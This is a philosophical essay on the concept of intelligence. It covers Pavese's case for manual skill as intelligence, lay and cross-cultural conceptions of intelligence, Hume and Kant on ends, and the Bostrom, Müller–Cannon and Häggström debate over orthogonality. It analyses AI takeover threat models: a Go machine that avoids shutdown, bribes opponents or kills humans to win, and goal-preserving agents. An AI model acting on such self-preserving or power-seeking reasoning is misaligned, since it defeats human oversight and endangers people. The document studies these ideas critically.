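Ana beats Ben at everything, so she comes out ahead under any weights. Whether she beats Carla depends on the weights. If all three tasks count equally, Ana wins by 24 to 20, but if theorems don't count, Carla wins by 17 to 15.

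Bostrom's idea of superintelligence is more like the comparison between Ana and Ben. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains of interest. A machine could meet this definition even if Crane is right that there is no single scale. The word "virtually" leaves room for argument, because people might care a great deal about one of the exceptions. Leike and Hutter's proof that no agent outdoes another across all computable environments does not undermine this definition, because the proof relies on environments designed to punish a particular agent, which are not what Bostrom means by domains of interest. The singularity requires even less, since only the ability to design better machines would have to keep improving.

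The computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Pinker says that a strategy is intelligent only relative to a goal and an environment. For example, a good strategy for winning a basketball game is a stupid one if the goal is to lose. He concludes that there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments, and that the idea of superintelligence is incoherent. Aaronson admits that he can't give necessary and sufficient conditions for superintelligence, but says a machine could do certain things that would convince him it was superintelligent. Pinker's premise seems right, but one agent could still be better than another at reaching almost any goal in almost any environment that people care about.

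One can reject a single scale of intelligence and still accept the idea of general intelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* rejects the assumption that all intelligent beings can be ranked roughly from less to more intelligent, but holds that a machine could have outstanding general intelligence and still fail at some obvious task.

### Pavese on manual and theoretical skill

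Ryle counted good boxing as intelligent, whereas Crane limits the word to cognitive tasks. Pavese asks whether practical and bodily skills, such as carpentry and gymnastics, show as much intelligence as theoretical and intellectual skills, such as mathematics and chess. She calls the view that only theoretical and intellectual skills are intelligent, or that they are especially so, *elitism*. Her own view, *socialism*, has two forms. Moderate socialism holds that all skilful behaviour is intelligent. Strong socialism adds that neither kind of skill is more intelligent in principle, though a particular mathematician may show more intelligence than a particular carpenter.

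Pavese finds elitism throughout the history of intelligence testing. The standard tests have never measured manual dexterity, and sports scientists treat tests of coordination as tests of fitness. Even Sternberg's concept of practical intelligence includes managing and organising but not dancing.

Her main argument starts from a definition that many philosophers and cognitive scientists share. Behaviour is intelligent if it is directed at a goal, adapts to new circumstances, and improves with experience. Expert bodily skill meets all three conditions. Competition climbers must climb unfamiliar walls after only a short inspection, and the most skilled potters are the most likely to succeed with new shapes and techniques. Experts can also keep learning for a very long time, whereas a wild zebra finch sings the same song all its life. A study of cigar makers published in 1959 included workers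 who had each made more than ten million cigars over seven years and were still getting faster.

This shows that bodily expertise is much more than mindless repetition. It is less clear that the three conditions are enough for intelligence. A person's immune system fights infections, copes with new ones and responds faster to those it has encountered before, but few people would call it intelligent. Pavese could answer that an immune system has no goals of its own. She would then have to explain what having a goal involves, and an elitist might say it involves thinking.

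Pavese acknowledges that Block's machine, with its giant table of stored replies, might satisfy her definition, so she also considers definitions based on internal processes. Here she relies on the principle that similar effects have similar causes. If the carpenter and the mathematician behave in equally flexible ways, similar mental processes are probably at work in both, and the elitist has to show otherwise. That is a reasonable starting point, but Block's example shows that similar behaviour can come from very different processes.

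She thinks the dispute matters morally because people value intelligence. If they rank theoretical skills above manual ones and no real difference justifies the ranking, they are likely to treat manual workers unfairly. That risk is a reason to check the ranking, but it can't show that the ranking is wrong. Hand, who ties intelligence to theorising, could say that the ranking follows from the meaning of the word "intelligence".

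Pavese's own evidence supports his claim as a description of how people use the word. The online lists she looked at of the world's most intelligent people include no outstanding athletes or artisans, and the phrase "manual intelligence" is rare compared with "manual dexterity". Her argument is more persuasive as a proposal for changing how we use the word. The change wouldn't commit us to Ryle's many kinds of intelligence, because carpentry and mathematics might both use a single general ability.

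### Asking English speakers

Philosophers who appeal to everyday usage mostly rely on their own sense of the language, while psychologists have asked other people. Sternberg (1980), in *People's Conceptions of Intelligence*, describes three experiments he ran with colleagues. They approached people studying in a college library, entering a supermarket or waiting for trains, and asked them to list behaviours typical of intelligent or unintelligent people. Experts on intelligence and another group of laypeople rated the behaviours. In the last experiment, laypeople judged the intelligence of fictitious people from written descriptions.

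The lay and expert participants had much the same clear picture of a typical intelligent person, and they used it to judge themselves and others. In a 1981 journal article on the work, Sternberg's group sorted the laypeople's picture into practical problem-solving, verbal ability and social competence, which included admitting mistakes and being on time for appointments.

A typical example can have features that a definition doesn't require, though. Most people's typical bird can fly, but they still count penguins as birds. Similarly, someone who lists punctuality as a mark of intelligence may still call a physicist intelligent when she arrives late. The answers may also depend on how researchers word the question. *Lay Definitions of Intelligence, Knowledge, and Memory* (2023) reports that people who explained what "being intelligent" means often mentioned knowledge but rarely creativity.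 Hardly any discussed whether intelligence is fixed or can grow, perhaps because the question made them think of specific behaviour.

### Asking in other languages

Serpell and his colleagues asked adults in a rural Chewa community in eastern Zambia which of the local children they knew well had *nzelu*, the closest Chewa word to "intelligence". They concluded that the word combines mental quickness with social responsibility, which includes being attentive, obedient and trustworthy. In a book on the research, quoted in Hunger for Culture's *Intelligence and Schooling*, Serpell says *nzelu* covers roughly what English speakers mean by "wisdom", "cleverness" and "responsibility". He warns readers not to treat it as equivalent to "intelligence".

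Elena Grigorenko and colleagues (2001) identified four terms relevant to intelligence in a Luo village in Kenya: *rieko* (knowledge and skill), *luoro* (respect), *winjo* (understanding how to handle real-life problems) and *paro* (initiative). Oppong writes in *Towards a Model of Valued Human Cognitive Abilities* (2020) that *rieko* can also serve as an umbrella term. Only three African studies qualified for Oppong's review, so there is very little evidence for generalising about the whole continent.

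A researcher's choice of translation may decide in advance whether these results show, as is often claimed, that some cultures include good conduct in intelligence. If we translate *nzelu* as "intelligence", the Chewa treat responsibility as part of intelligence. But if we translate it as "wisdom", they agree with Aristotle that a wise person must also be good, and we have learned nothing about their view of intelligence. The interviews would be the same either way. With the Luo terms, we have to decide whether respect is part of one large concept or a separate quality with its own name.

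Serpell (2021) says in *Culture-Sensitive Communication in Applied Developmental Research* that translation assumes some kind of equivalence. Oppong thinks that African languages have no exact equivalent of "intelligence", so he turns to the Akan words for knowledge and wisdom, *nimdeɛ* and *nyansa*. English has separate words for intelligence and wisdom, so the professors and laypeople in Sternberg's *Implicit Theories of Intelligence, Creativity, and Wisdom* (1985) could list the behaviour of an ideally intelligent person and of an ideally wise one as two separate tasks. A researcher who gave Chewa speakers the same two tasks might have to use *nzelu* for both.

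The psychologist Mallory Wober asked people in Uganda to rate the Ganda word *obugezi*, which is close to "intelligence", on scales between opposites such as slow and fast. Rural villagers rated it closer to slow, and urban schoolteachers rated it closer to fast. Both groups were rating the same word, so the difference doesn't depend on how we translate it. People who share a language may therefore disagree about what an intelligent person is like.

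Research on Chinese conceptions of intelligence also gives mixed results. *On Human Intelligence* describes a study in Taiwan that found five factors, including skill with other people and "intellectual self-effacement". It also describes an earlier study that found only verbal reasoning, nonverbal reasoning and rote memory. The results may differ because of the studies' samples, methods or dates.

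Researchers could learn more by telling Chewa speakers about the poisoner, asking whether he has *nzelu*, and seeing whether those who say yes change their minds after hearing why he wanted the poison. That would help to show whether responsibility is a condition for using the word or only something that adults hope to find in a bright child. It wouldn't show whether the Chewa word or the English one picks out the more useful quality, because that depends on what we want the word for.

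### Do wrongdoers seem less competent?

People who don't include goodness in the meaning of intelligence may still think that wrongdoers are less able. In *Unethical and Inept?*, Stellar and Willer (2018) tested this with 1,567 people in the United States, using ratings of competence.

In a pilot survey of 98 adults, 80 per cent said that you can't judge how competent someone is at his job from immoral behaviour in his private life. But people did use such behaviour when they judged individuals. In one of the main experiments, 490 students read about men who had done something good or bad outside work, such as caring for an elderly parent or neglecting one, and rated how good each man was at his job from 0 to 10. The men who had behaved well averaged 7.4, and those who had behaved badly averaged 4.6. Men who had failed to learn a new skill, such as swimming, averaged 6.3. The students seem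 to have treated bad behaviour as stronger evidence that a man was bad at his job than failing to learn a skill.

Stellar and Willer think people see a wrongdoer as poor at understanding others, and therefore as less competent. Their evidence for this explanation is weaker. In one experiment, 193 adults guessed how a man would do on tests of social intelligence and on general tests, including an IQ test. Guesses about his social intelligence helped to explain the lower ratings of competence, but not once the analysis accounted for guesses about his general intelligence. Stellar and Willer advise caution about that result.

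In their last experiment, participants rated a moral man 0.88 points higher than an immoral man on a ten-point scale. When participants also learned that the man was socially skilled, the difference fell to 0.30, which was too small to distinguish from chance. But the drop from 0.88 to 0.30 could also be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that social skill cancels the effect.

People in these experiments inferred lower competence from wrongdoing, but that doesn't show that decency is part of what they mean by "competence", let alone "intelligence". Someone who hears that a man is seven feet tall may guess that he is good at basketball, but "tall" doesn't mean "good at basketball". The experiments also didn't test whether wrongdoers really are less competent.

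### Doing something well and doing something good

Crane compares "intelligent" with "rational" and "moral", and all three are words of appraisal. But we can appraise the same action by different standards and reach opposite verdicts. For example, we can admire the flawless engraving on a forged banknote while thinking that the forger should go to prison.

Hand applies the philosopher Peter Geach's distinction between two kinds of adjective to the footballer. A red car is a car and is red, but calling someone a good burglar only means that he meets the standard for burglars, which is getting into houses without being caught. On Ryle's account, the poisoner likewise acted intelligently if he poisoned well by the standards of poisoning, and people can say so without approving of it.

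The fact that "intelligent" is a word of praise therefore doesn't show that it includes moral approval, since we can also praise a cruel man's singing. But Crane's analysis doesn't show that moral standards have no place in judging intelligence either. Someone might hold that choosing what to live for is a cognitive task, which people can do well or badly. On that view, the poisoner could have killed his aunt with great skill while judging very poorly what mattered.

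## Whether intelligence includes judging which goals are worth pursuing

Anyone who counts choosing what to live for as part of intelligence could mean one of three things:

- Intelligence includes the capacity to assess final goals.
- People who use this capacity well end up with good goals.
- People with bad goals are to that extent unintelligent.

One can accept only the first claim. Suppose the man who poisoned his aunt had once spent a month examining his life, noticed that he cared only about his own comfort, and found no reason to change. He had the capacity to assess his goals, and he used it. Whether he used it badly depends on whether there is a correct answer about which goals are worth pursuing, and philosophers disagree about that.

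One can also accept the first two claims and reject the last. A person may have a bad goal because he never thought about it, or because he saw that it was bad and gave in to temptation. He may still have the ability to judge goals, even if he failed to use it. Sternberg, however, makes the last claim true of adaptive intelligence by definition, so he needs no theory of how people arrive at their goals.

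### Hume and Kant on reason and ends

The Scottish philosopher David Hume denied that reason can judge final goals. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he argued that people use reason to work out how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and to discover what causes what. Neither moves anyone to act without some desire. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay what he owes, and knowing that a stove is hot keeps people away only if they mind being burnt. Hume also argued that a desire, unlike a belief, doesn't represent anything, so it can't be true or false and reason can't correct it. He concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

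A blog article from Oxford University Press (2015) explains the same view in terms of fit. People should change beliefs that don't fit the world, but try to change the world when it doesn't fit their desires.

Hume recognized two kinds of mistake. A man may long for a fruit because he wrongly thinks it delicious, and his longing stops when he learns the truth. Or he may choose means that won't work. Beyond that, Hume thought it was not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. He didn't approve of this preference, but he thought that we condemn cruelty through moral feeling. His followers can therefore call the poisoner wicked without calling him unreasonable.

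In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described rules of skill, which tell people how to reach an end whether or not the end is good. He argued that the instructions a doctor needs to cure a man and those a poisoner needs to be sure of killing him are equally good in the sense that each set achieves its purpose.

But Kant thought that reason also gives commands that don't depend on what anyone wants. One way to find them is to ask whether you could will that everybody act on your principle. A man who needs money considers borrowing it on a promise to repay that he knows he can't keep. If everyone in difficulty did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his own wouldn't get him the loan. Kant also expressed the command as a duty to treat people always as ends and never merely as means. The poisoner breaks this duty because he treats his aunt as an obstacle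 to getting her money.

Hume and Kant disagree mainly about whether reason can move someone to act without a prior desire. A follower of Hume can accept that the borrower's principle would defeat itself if everyone adopted it, and still ask why the borrower should mind, since not everyone will. Kant answers that a rational being who grasps the moral law comes to respect it, and that this respect can move him to act even if no prior desire does.

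Müller and Cannon attribute to Kant the view that higher levels of "rationality or intelligence" bring better moral insight and better moral motivation. This seems fair for rationality, if that means letting reason govern one's will, but less so for intelligence. Kant begins the *Groundwork* by saying that understanding, wit and judgement can do great harm in someone whose will is not good. He also thought that ordinary people know what duty requires without science or philosophy. So he held that reason judges ends, but he didn't think wicked people were stupid. Some later writers in his tradition also separate intelligence from the ability to judge ends. An Aeon essay inspired by Kant and Hegel, for example, distinguishes intelligence from personhood.

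### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argued that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want something that people would find pointless. He first warned against assuming that other minds want what we want. To illustrate the mistake, he used an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the dangers of AI. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed a monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress, and the artists presumably never considered whether a creature such as a giant insect would be attracted to a human.

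Even a monster that evolved would probably share some of our concerns, because evolved creatures tend to care about food, injury and offspring. A machine need not have any of these concerns. Bostrom's examples of goals it might have are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the digits of pi forever, and making as many paperclips as possible.

Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can search for good plans in the service of any goal, so his orthogonality thesis places intelligence and final goals on perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent.

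He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a highly intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He added that the thesis concerns what is possible, and that giving a machine a particular goal might be very hard in practice.

The obvious objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover what is good and therefore want it. If Hume was right that no belief can move an agent without a desire, this objection fails. But Bostrom didn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, so he gave three other ways it could be true.

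Even if the belief that murder is wrong can motivate people, other desires may be stronger. A man might hold that belief and be moved by it, but want money more. This possibility is the most convincing of the three because it is familiar from human life, though a Kantian may doubt that such a desire would survive a full understanding of why murder is wrong.

An agent might also be highly intelligent without acquiring the moral beliefs that would motivate it. If moral facts exist, such an agent would be ignorant of something. Bostrom has to say that this ignorance doesn't reduce its intelligence, and his definition allows him to.

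Finally, Bostrom conjectures that engineers could build a system so unlike us that it has nothing corresponding to beliefs or desires, yet still steers the world very effectively towards some outcome.

### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and when Tuesday arrives he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

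Such a man could plan very well. If he is offered a painful operation on Tuesday or a painless one on Wednesday that leaves a slight ache, he books the one on Tuesday. If he is a good planner, he also foresees that he will try to cancel on Tuesday morning, so he pays a large non-refundable deposit to deter himself.

Parfit thought this preference irrational, since the day of the week is no reason to disregard pain. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man isn't necessarily unintelligent, because his instrumental rationality may be perfect. For the same reason, Bostrom states his thesis in terms of intelligence rather than rationality, which some philosophers define to include responding to objective reasons. He would likewise say that even if moral facts exist and move everyone who fully understands them, an agent might plan superbly while lacking the faculty needed to understand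 them.

Parfit's example helps distinguish good planning from a bad preference. It doesn't show that one mind could have both, because the man is imaginary and his good planning is part of the description.

### What follows from the definition alone

Under Bostrom's definition, a bad goal can't in itself make an agent less intelligent. This follows from the definition alone, so it isn't evidence about actual minds. Similarly, if we define strength as the ability to lift heavy things, a bad diet doesn't in itself make anyone weaker, because the definition doesn't mention diet. Physiologists would still have to find out whether someone could stay strong on a bad diet.

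Bostrom's thesis that nearly every combination of intelligence and goals is possible also needs more support than a definition. His main argument is that a search for plans works the same way for any goal. A navigation program, for example, can find the quickest route to a hospital or an aunt's house, and the user changes only the address. If engineers could build a far more capable planner whose goal could be replaced in the same way, the thesis would be true.

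This is a good argument that the combinations are possible, but people don't seem to work like navigation programs. What people care about affects what they notice, study and remember, and Heylighen thinks this is true of all evolved intelligence. Their experiences also change what they care about. If every highly intelligent mind had to learn this way, some combinations might be impossible. Nobody has shown that every such mind must, and anyone who denies the thesis needs to show something of the kind, because a single brilliant mind with a pointless goal would prove that combination possible.

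The thesis implies that the paperclip machine is possible, but not that it is likely. *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026) argues that such thought experiments tell us less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears. That is a reasonable objection to treating the paperclip machine as a forecast. Bostrom himself bases predictions about what a machine will want on what its designers intend, whose brain they copied (if they copied one), and which subgoals, such as staying in existence, would help with almost any final goal.

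### The charge that the word changes its meaning

Müller and Cannon think this definition causes trouble when people use the thesis to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct the argument as follows.

1. AI could realistically become superintelligent, and people would then be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

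They believe that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first premise it means general intelligence, the kind people have but more of it. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, which takes goals as given. If so, the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of intelligence in both premises. If that meaning is general intelligence, they conclude, the second premise would need substantial new arguments. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, sometimes for ethical reasons. For example, someone brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could reconsider and stop. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind that exceeds ours in nearly every way couldn't do the same.

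Suppose instead that intelligence is instrumental in both. Programs already play the board game Go better than any human being, yet nobody expects one to destroy the world, because it deals only with the board. To become dangerous, it would have to take into account things outside the game that affect its chances, such as electricity, money and its opponent's fears. Müller and Cannon call this moving between *frames*. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. An adult playing chess with a small child also changes frames when she remembers that the point is for both to enjoy themselves and lets the child win.

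Müller and Cannon illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary superintelligent Go machine. Those who fear such a machine suppose it would think that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they suppose it could not think that winning by playing well is more honourable than winning by bribery, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal, or that some things matter more than its winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line arbitrary. If the machine can work out what is relevant in so many other respects, they ask, why would it not also see that it should reflect on its goal?

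The line is less arbitrary than they suggest. The thoughts on the first list are all about how to win, so a machine whose goal is to win has a reason to look for them. That goal gives it no similar reason to consider whether winning is honourable. It might still do so, but being able to search more widely for ways to win doesn't guarantee that it will.

The evidence from humans also supports less than Müller and Cannon need. Some people reflect on their goals and improve them, but others keep bad goals or adopt worse ones. That people can revise their goals doesn't show that every general intelligence would revise a bad one, and the orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible. Müller and Cannon also overstate the thesis by saying it denies *any* relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals. More intelligent agents might well reflect more often and more deeply,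 and nearly any goal could still survive in some of them.

### How an agent would judge a new goal

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, since people can and the machine by definition exceeds them. He leaves open how often it would do so, but he thinks it would rarely change its final goal afterwards, because the only standard it would have for comparing the old goal with a new one is the old goal itself.

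Suppose that a machine that wants paperclips considers switching to the preservation of ecosystems, and expects these (invented) results:

| | Paperclips made | Forests saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Switch to the new goal | 1,000 | 50 |

Someone who already cares about ecosystems will use the second column and recommend switching. The machine hasn't switched yet, so it uses the first column and keeps its goal.

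A paperclip maximizer would change its goal if doing so produced more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger machine capturing it and offering a deal. If the maximizer refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal, its captor will destroy it, along with every paperclip the captor can find. If the maximizer agrees, the captor will maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer accepts and rewrites its goal.

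Bostrom had made a similar argument in 2012, and he listed other exceptions. An agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others would trust it enough to make deals with it. It might simplify its goals because they took up too much memory. Or it might already want to become an agent motivated by compassion.

The last exception seems the most important for human beings. Many people want to care about what is worth caring about, even when they aren't sure what that is. If the poisoner wanted this, his present goals would give him a reason to listen to someone who told him that comfort wasn't worth a life. So an agent that judges new goals by its present ones may be rigid or open-minded, depending on what its present goals are.

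The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook, see that ecosystems matter more, and switch goals. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. This answer is consistent, but it makes his conclusion nearly true by definition, because one can redescribe any change of final goal this way afterwards.

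His argument also covers only changes that an agent decides to make. The girl who took up the violin to please her parents and came to love music never compared the two goals and picked one. A machine that learned from experience might also change its goals without choosing to, unless it foresaw the change and prevented it.

### What the Go machine could conclude

Häggström replies to the Go example by distinguishing two senses in which a thought may be accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that the thought is true. A superintelligent machine could consider anything we can, including ethics. But greater intelligence should make some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because an intelligent agent avoids false beliefs.

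Müller and Cannon list several thoughts that the machine cannot think, including that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. Häggström asks what "negative utility" means here. For an agent whose only goal is to win at Go, it means winning fewer games. If everything else is equal, including the number of games won, killing all humans has a utility of exactly zero for this agent, so the statement is false and good reasoning would lead the machine to reject it.

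Müller and Cannon could answer that they meant utility for everyone, not for the machine. Häggström anticipates this and considers two readings that don't depend on the machine's goal. Killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments, and it might reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could fully understand both facts, but neither bears on Go, so it has no reason to act on them.

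A purely instrumental reasoner could reach some of the thoughts on Müller and Cannon's list more easily than others. For example, it would have grounds to agree that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because an agent with incompatible goals might keep undoing its own work.

Häggström also suggests that our willingness to change goals may come from confusion about what we want. He thinks a machine that never wavers is clearer about its goals, and that its nearest human equivalent may be a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for his next dose. This is a strange example for his purpose, because many addicts desperately wish they didn't want the drug. Their trouble is a conflict between what they want and what they want to want, and resolving it by giving up heroin would hardly make them more confused.

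He also doubts that any intelligence is non-instrumental, since he can't think of an aspect of it that wouldn't serve some goal. That may be true, but it doesn't remove the distinction Müller and Cannon drew. If judging which ends are worthwhile counts as instrumental because it serves the goal of living well, then instrumental intelligence includes the capacity they said it lacked.

### What moral realism would change

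The argument would look different if the machine could discover that it *ought* not to kill everyone, whatever its goals. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anybody thinks or wants. Häggström points out that this wouldn't be enough to change the machine's behaviour. Two further things would have to be true:

- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what morality requires.
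- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires will act on it.

Häggström calls the combination of all three claims the *Moral Realism Tall Order*. If moral truths exist but some highly intelligent minds can't detect them, a paperclip machine might be unable to detect them too. If it can detect them but isn't motivated by them, it might write an excellent ethics textbook and still keep making paperclips. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström is sceptical of the combination.

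If the combination is true, though, most of Häggström's reply to Müller and Cannon fails. The machine would judge goals by a standard other than its present goal, and it would act on that standard. Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors is somewhat circular because it assumes that a machine could have paperclips as a stable final goal. If the Tall Order were true, a sufficiently intelligent machine couldn't keep such a goal.

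Bostrom's thesis might still be true, depending on which kind of intelligence leads to moral knowledge. If skill at planning eventually leads to moral insight, then many final goals become impossible for very skilled planners, and the thesis is false. If moral insight needs a separate faculty, an agent could plan very well without it, and the thesis could be true even if moral facts exist.

The Tall Order wouldn't guarantee people's safety either. Suppose it turned out that we ought to maximise pleasure. Human bodies are presumably not the most efficient way to produce pleasure from a given amount of matter, so a perfectly moral machine might have reason to replace us with something more efficient. Bostrom considered this possibility in *Superintelligence* and suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to maximise pleasure.

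Nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, so Häggström treats it as a reason to lower one's estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Suppose, for simplicity, that someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true. If they give it a one in four chance of being true, their overall estimate is three-quarters of 20 per cent, or 15 per cent.

Müller and Cannon consider whether rejecting moral realism could rescue the argument for existential risk. If no goal is better than any other, there is nothing to discover by reflecting on goals, and even a general intelligence could keep whatever goal it had. They object that people who warn of human extinction could then say only that it is bad by their own standards, and couldn't discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man. He doubts moral realism himself and argues about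 ethics almost daily. People who share some concerns can give one another reasons whether or not there are moral facts, as they do when they discuss how to bring up their children.

### Who should judge the goals

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use the term *instrumentality thesis* for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever final goals an agent has, and they find this view in the definitions of Russell and of Legg and Hutter. A different definition could include working out which goals are worth pursuing. Machines with this ability could judge the goals people gave them and might refuse to pursue some. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think that choosing between subservient machines and machines that help people decide on goals is a question of values, and that a definition that leaves out judging goals favors the subservient kind.

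The instrumentality thesis is different from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, though some writers treat them as the same. The instrumentality thesis is a view about what intelligence is, while the orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Someone could reject the instrumentality thesis, counting good judgement about goals as part of intelligence, and still fear that engineers will build a system that plans very well but lacks that judgement.

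A definition also doesn't commit engineers to a design. An engineer who uses "intelligence" as Bostrom does can still try to build a machine that refuses to help with a murder, and she may describe it as having better goals rather than more intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are right that the choice of words may influence what people think of trying. But a machine that can question its orders is an improvement only if it questions the right ones. If its judgement is poor, it may refuse a nurse who asks about the dose of a medicine and help a poisoner who tells a convincing story.

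The philosopher Sasha Mudd is more concerned about people who stop asking what their own goals should be. In an October 2026 essay for Aeon, she discusses machine intelligence in terms of the dispute between Hume and Kant. Neely (2026), in *Boards ask how a model performs*, reports that she traces much of the AI field to Hume's picture of reason as a servant. Engineers judge a system by how well it optimises goals set from outside, which appeals to them because they can measure and sell the result. Mudd objects that somebody still has to decide whether the goal is worth pursuing, and that under this definition the decision passes unnoticed to whoever controls the system's objective. In her words, "what cannot be justified openly is smuggled in as architecture". Goals that nobody has debated, such as growth or the time users spend on a website, then become defaults.

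In *Why real intelligence is something more than optimisation*, a commentary with the same title as Mudd's essay, Stephen Downes (2026), who writes about education and technology, praises the essay's account of the two philosophers but disagrees with its conclusion. He adds that Mudd should have discussed Hume's idea of a moral sense. This omission matters because a follower of Hume doesn't have to accept whatever goals a company has chosen. They can say that the company's treatment of users disgusts them, find that others feel the same, and campaign for a change.

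Mudd's worry doesn't depend on accepting Kant. Whatever people think intelligence is, they can object when a few engineers choose a goal for millions of people without telling them. Mudd also fears, in a passage Downes quotes, that people will get used to being "predicted, nudged, ranked and served" and lose the confidence to ask which ends deserve their loyalty. In an earlier column for the magazine Prospect, she similarly warned that quick answers from machines may leave people with no reason to work anything out when learning. The machines that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues imagine might make this worse. If a machine had good judgement about goals, people would be tempted to use its judgement in place of their own, unless it helped them to think and didn't simply tell them which goals to pursue.

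### Where the disagreement is only about a word

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers recommends testing disagreements of this kind by having the two sides stop using the disputed word and see whether they still disagree.

Bostrom would call the man who ignores future Tuesdays intelligent, while someone who counts judging goals as part of intelligence would call him unintelligent in one respect. This disagreement is verbal, because both agree that he plans well, has an odd preference, and will book the operation for Tuesday. Parfit and Hume would disagree about whether his preference is contrary to reason. That dispute is real, but it isn't about what he will do, and no experiment on him would settle it.

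The dispute over whether all intelligence is instrumental is also largely verbal, since Häggström and his critics agree that people can think about their goals. But they would predict different behavior from a superintelligent Go machine with every work of moral philosophy in its memory. Müller and Cannon would expect it to wonder whether winning was worth so much, and perhaps to change its goal. Häggström would expect it to understand the books better than their authors did, and to use them to predict its opponent's behavior.

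Their prediction could fail in several ways. The machine might never evaluate its current goal, might have no standard for evaluating it except the goal itself, or might identify a better standard but have no motivation to follow it. Merely adding goal-judging to the definition of intelligence doesn't address any of these possibilities, because changing the definition doesn't change what the machine will do.

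Stuart Armstrong, another researcher on AI risk, suggested to Häggström the example of a thousand machines that each start with a different final goal, become superintelligent, and revise their goals until they no longer want to change them. If the orthogonality thesis holds even after so much reflection, a machine could end up with nearly any goal. If the Moral Realism Tall Order is true, they should all end up with the same one. Häggström also considers the cases in between, in which the machines settle on a limited set of goals, a few of them good for people and others terrible. Designers then couldn't give a machine any lasting goal they liked, but they could try to find out which starting points lead to the good ones.

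## Whether ability, wisdom and good conduct go together

Psychologists have measured how often ability, good judgement and decent behaviour occur together in people, and AI researchers have begun to ask similar questions about language models, though nobody can yet run Armstrong's experiment with a thousand superintelligent machines. If nearly everyone with high test scores were also wise and well behaved, a single word for all three would be convenient and rarely misleading.

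Most of the results are correlations, and small correlations are hard to picture. It helps to imagine picking two people at random and asking how often the one with the higher test score is also the wiser. If the two qualities are unrelated, the answer is 50 times in 100. With a correlation of 0.12 it is about 54 times, and with a correlation of 0.54 about 68. (This assumes that both qualities follow the usual bell curve.)

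### Test scores and wisdom

Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, pooled published and unpublished studies that had measured both wisdom and intelligence. They found 56 correlations from 17 samples, and the average was 0.12. But the figure depends a good deal on how the researchers measured wisdom:

| Measure of wisdom | What participants do | Correlation with intelligence |
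|---|---|---|
| Berlin wisdom paradigm | Think aloud about somebody else's hard problem | 0.22 |
| Bremen wisdom paradigm | Discuss their own strengths and weaknesses as a friend | 0.08 |
| Grossmann's wise reasoning | Predict how a conflict will unfold, and why | 0.05 |
| Questionnaires, combined | Rate statements about themselves | 0.03 |

Only the Berlin figure is large enough to distinguish from zero. In a typical Berlin problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what one might consider and do. Trained raters score the answers on knowledge of human life, knowledge of how to deal with it, attention to context, tolerance of other people's values, and handling of uncertainty.

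Well-read, articulate people have an advantage on these measures that may have little to do with wisdom. Across all the measures, wisdom scores correlated 0.21 with tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, but only 0.07 with tests of quick or abstract reasoning. The adviser who left school early might say less to a researcher about an imaginary girl than she would to a longtime neighbour about a real one.

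Questionnaires have a different problem because wise people, who know their limits, may rate themselves lower than overconfident fools do. Scores on one popular questionnaire correlated 0.27 with people's tendency to give socially approved answers, considerably more than they correlated with intelligence.

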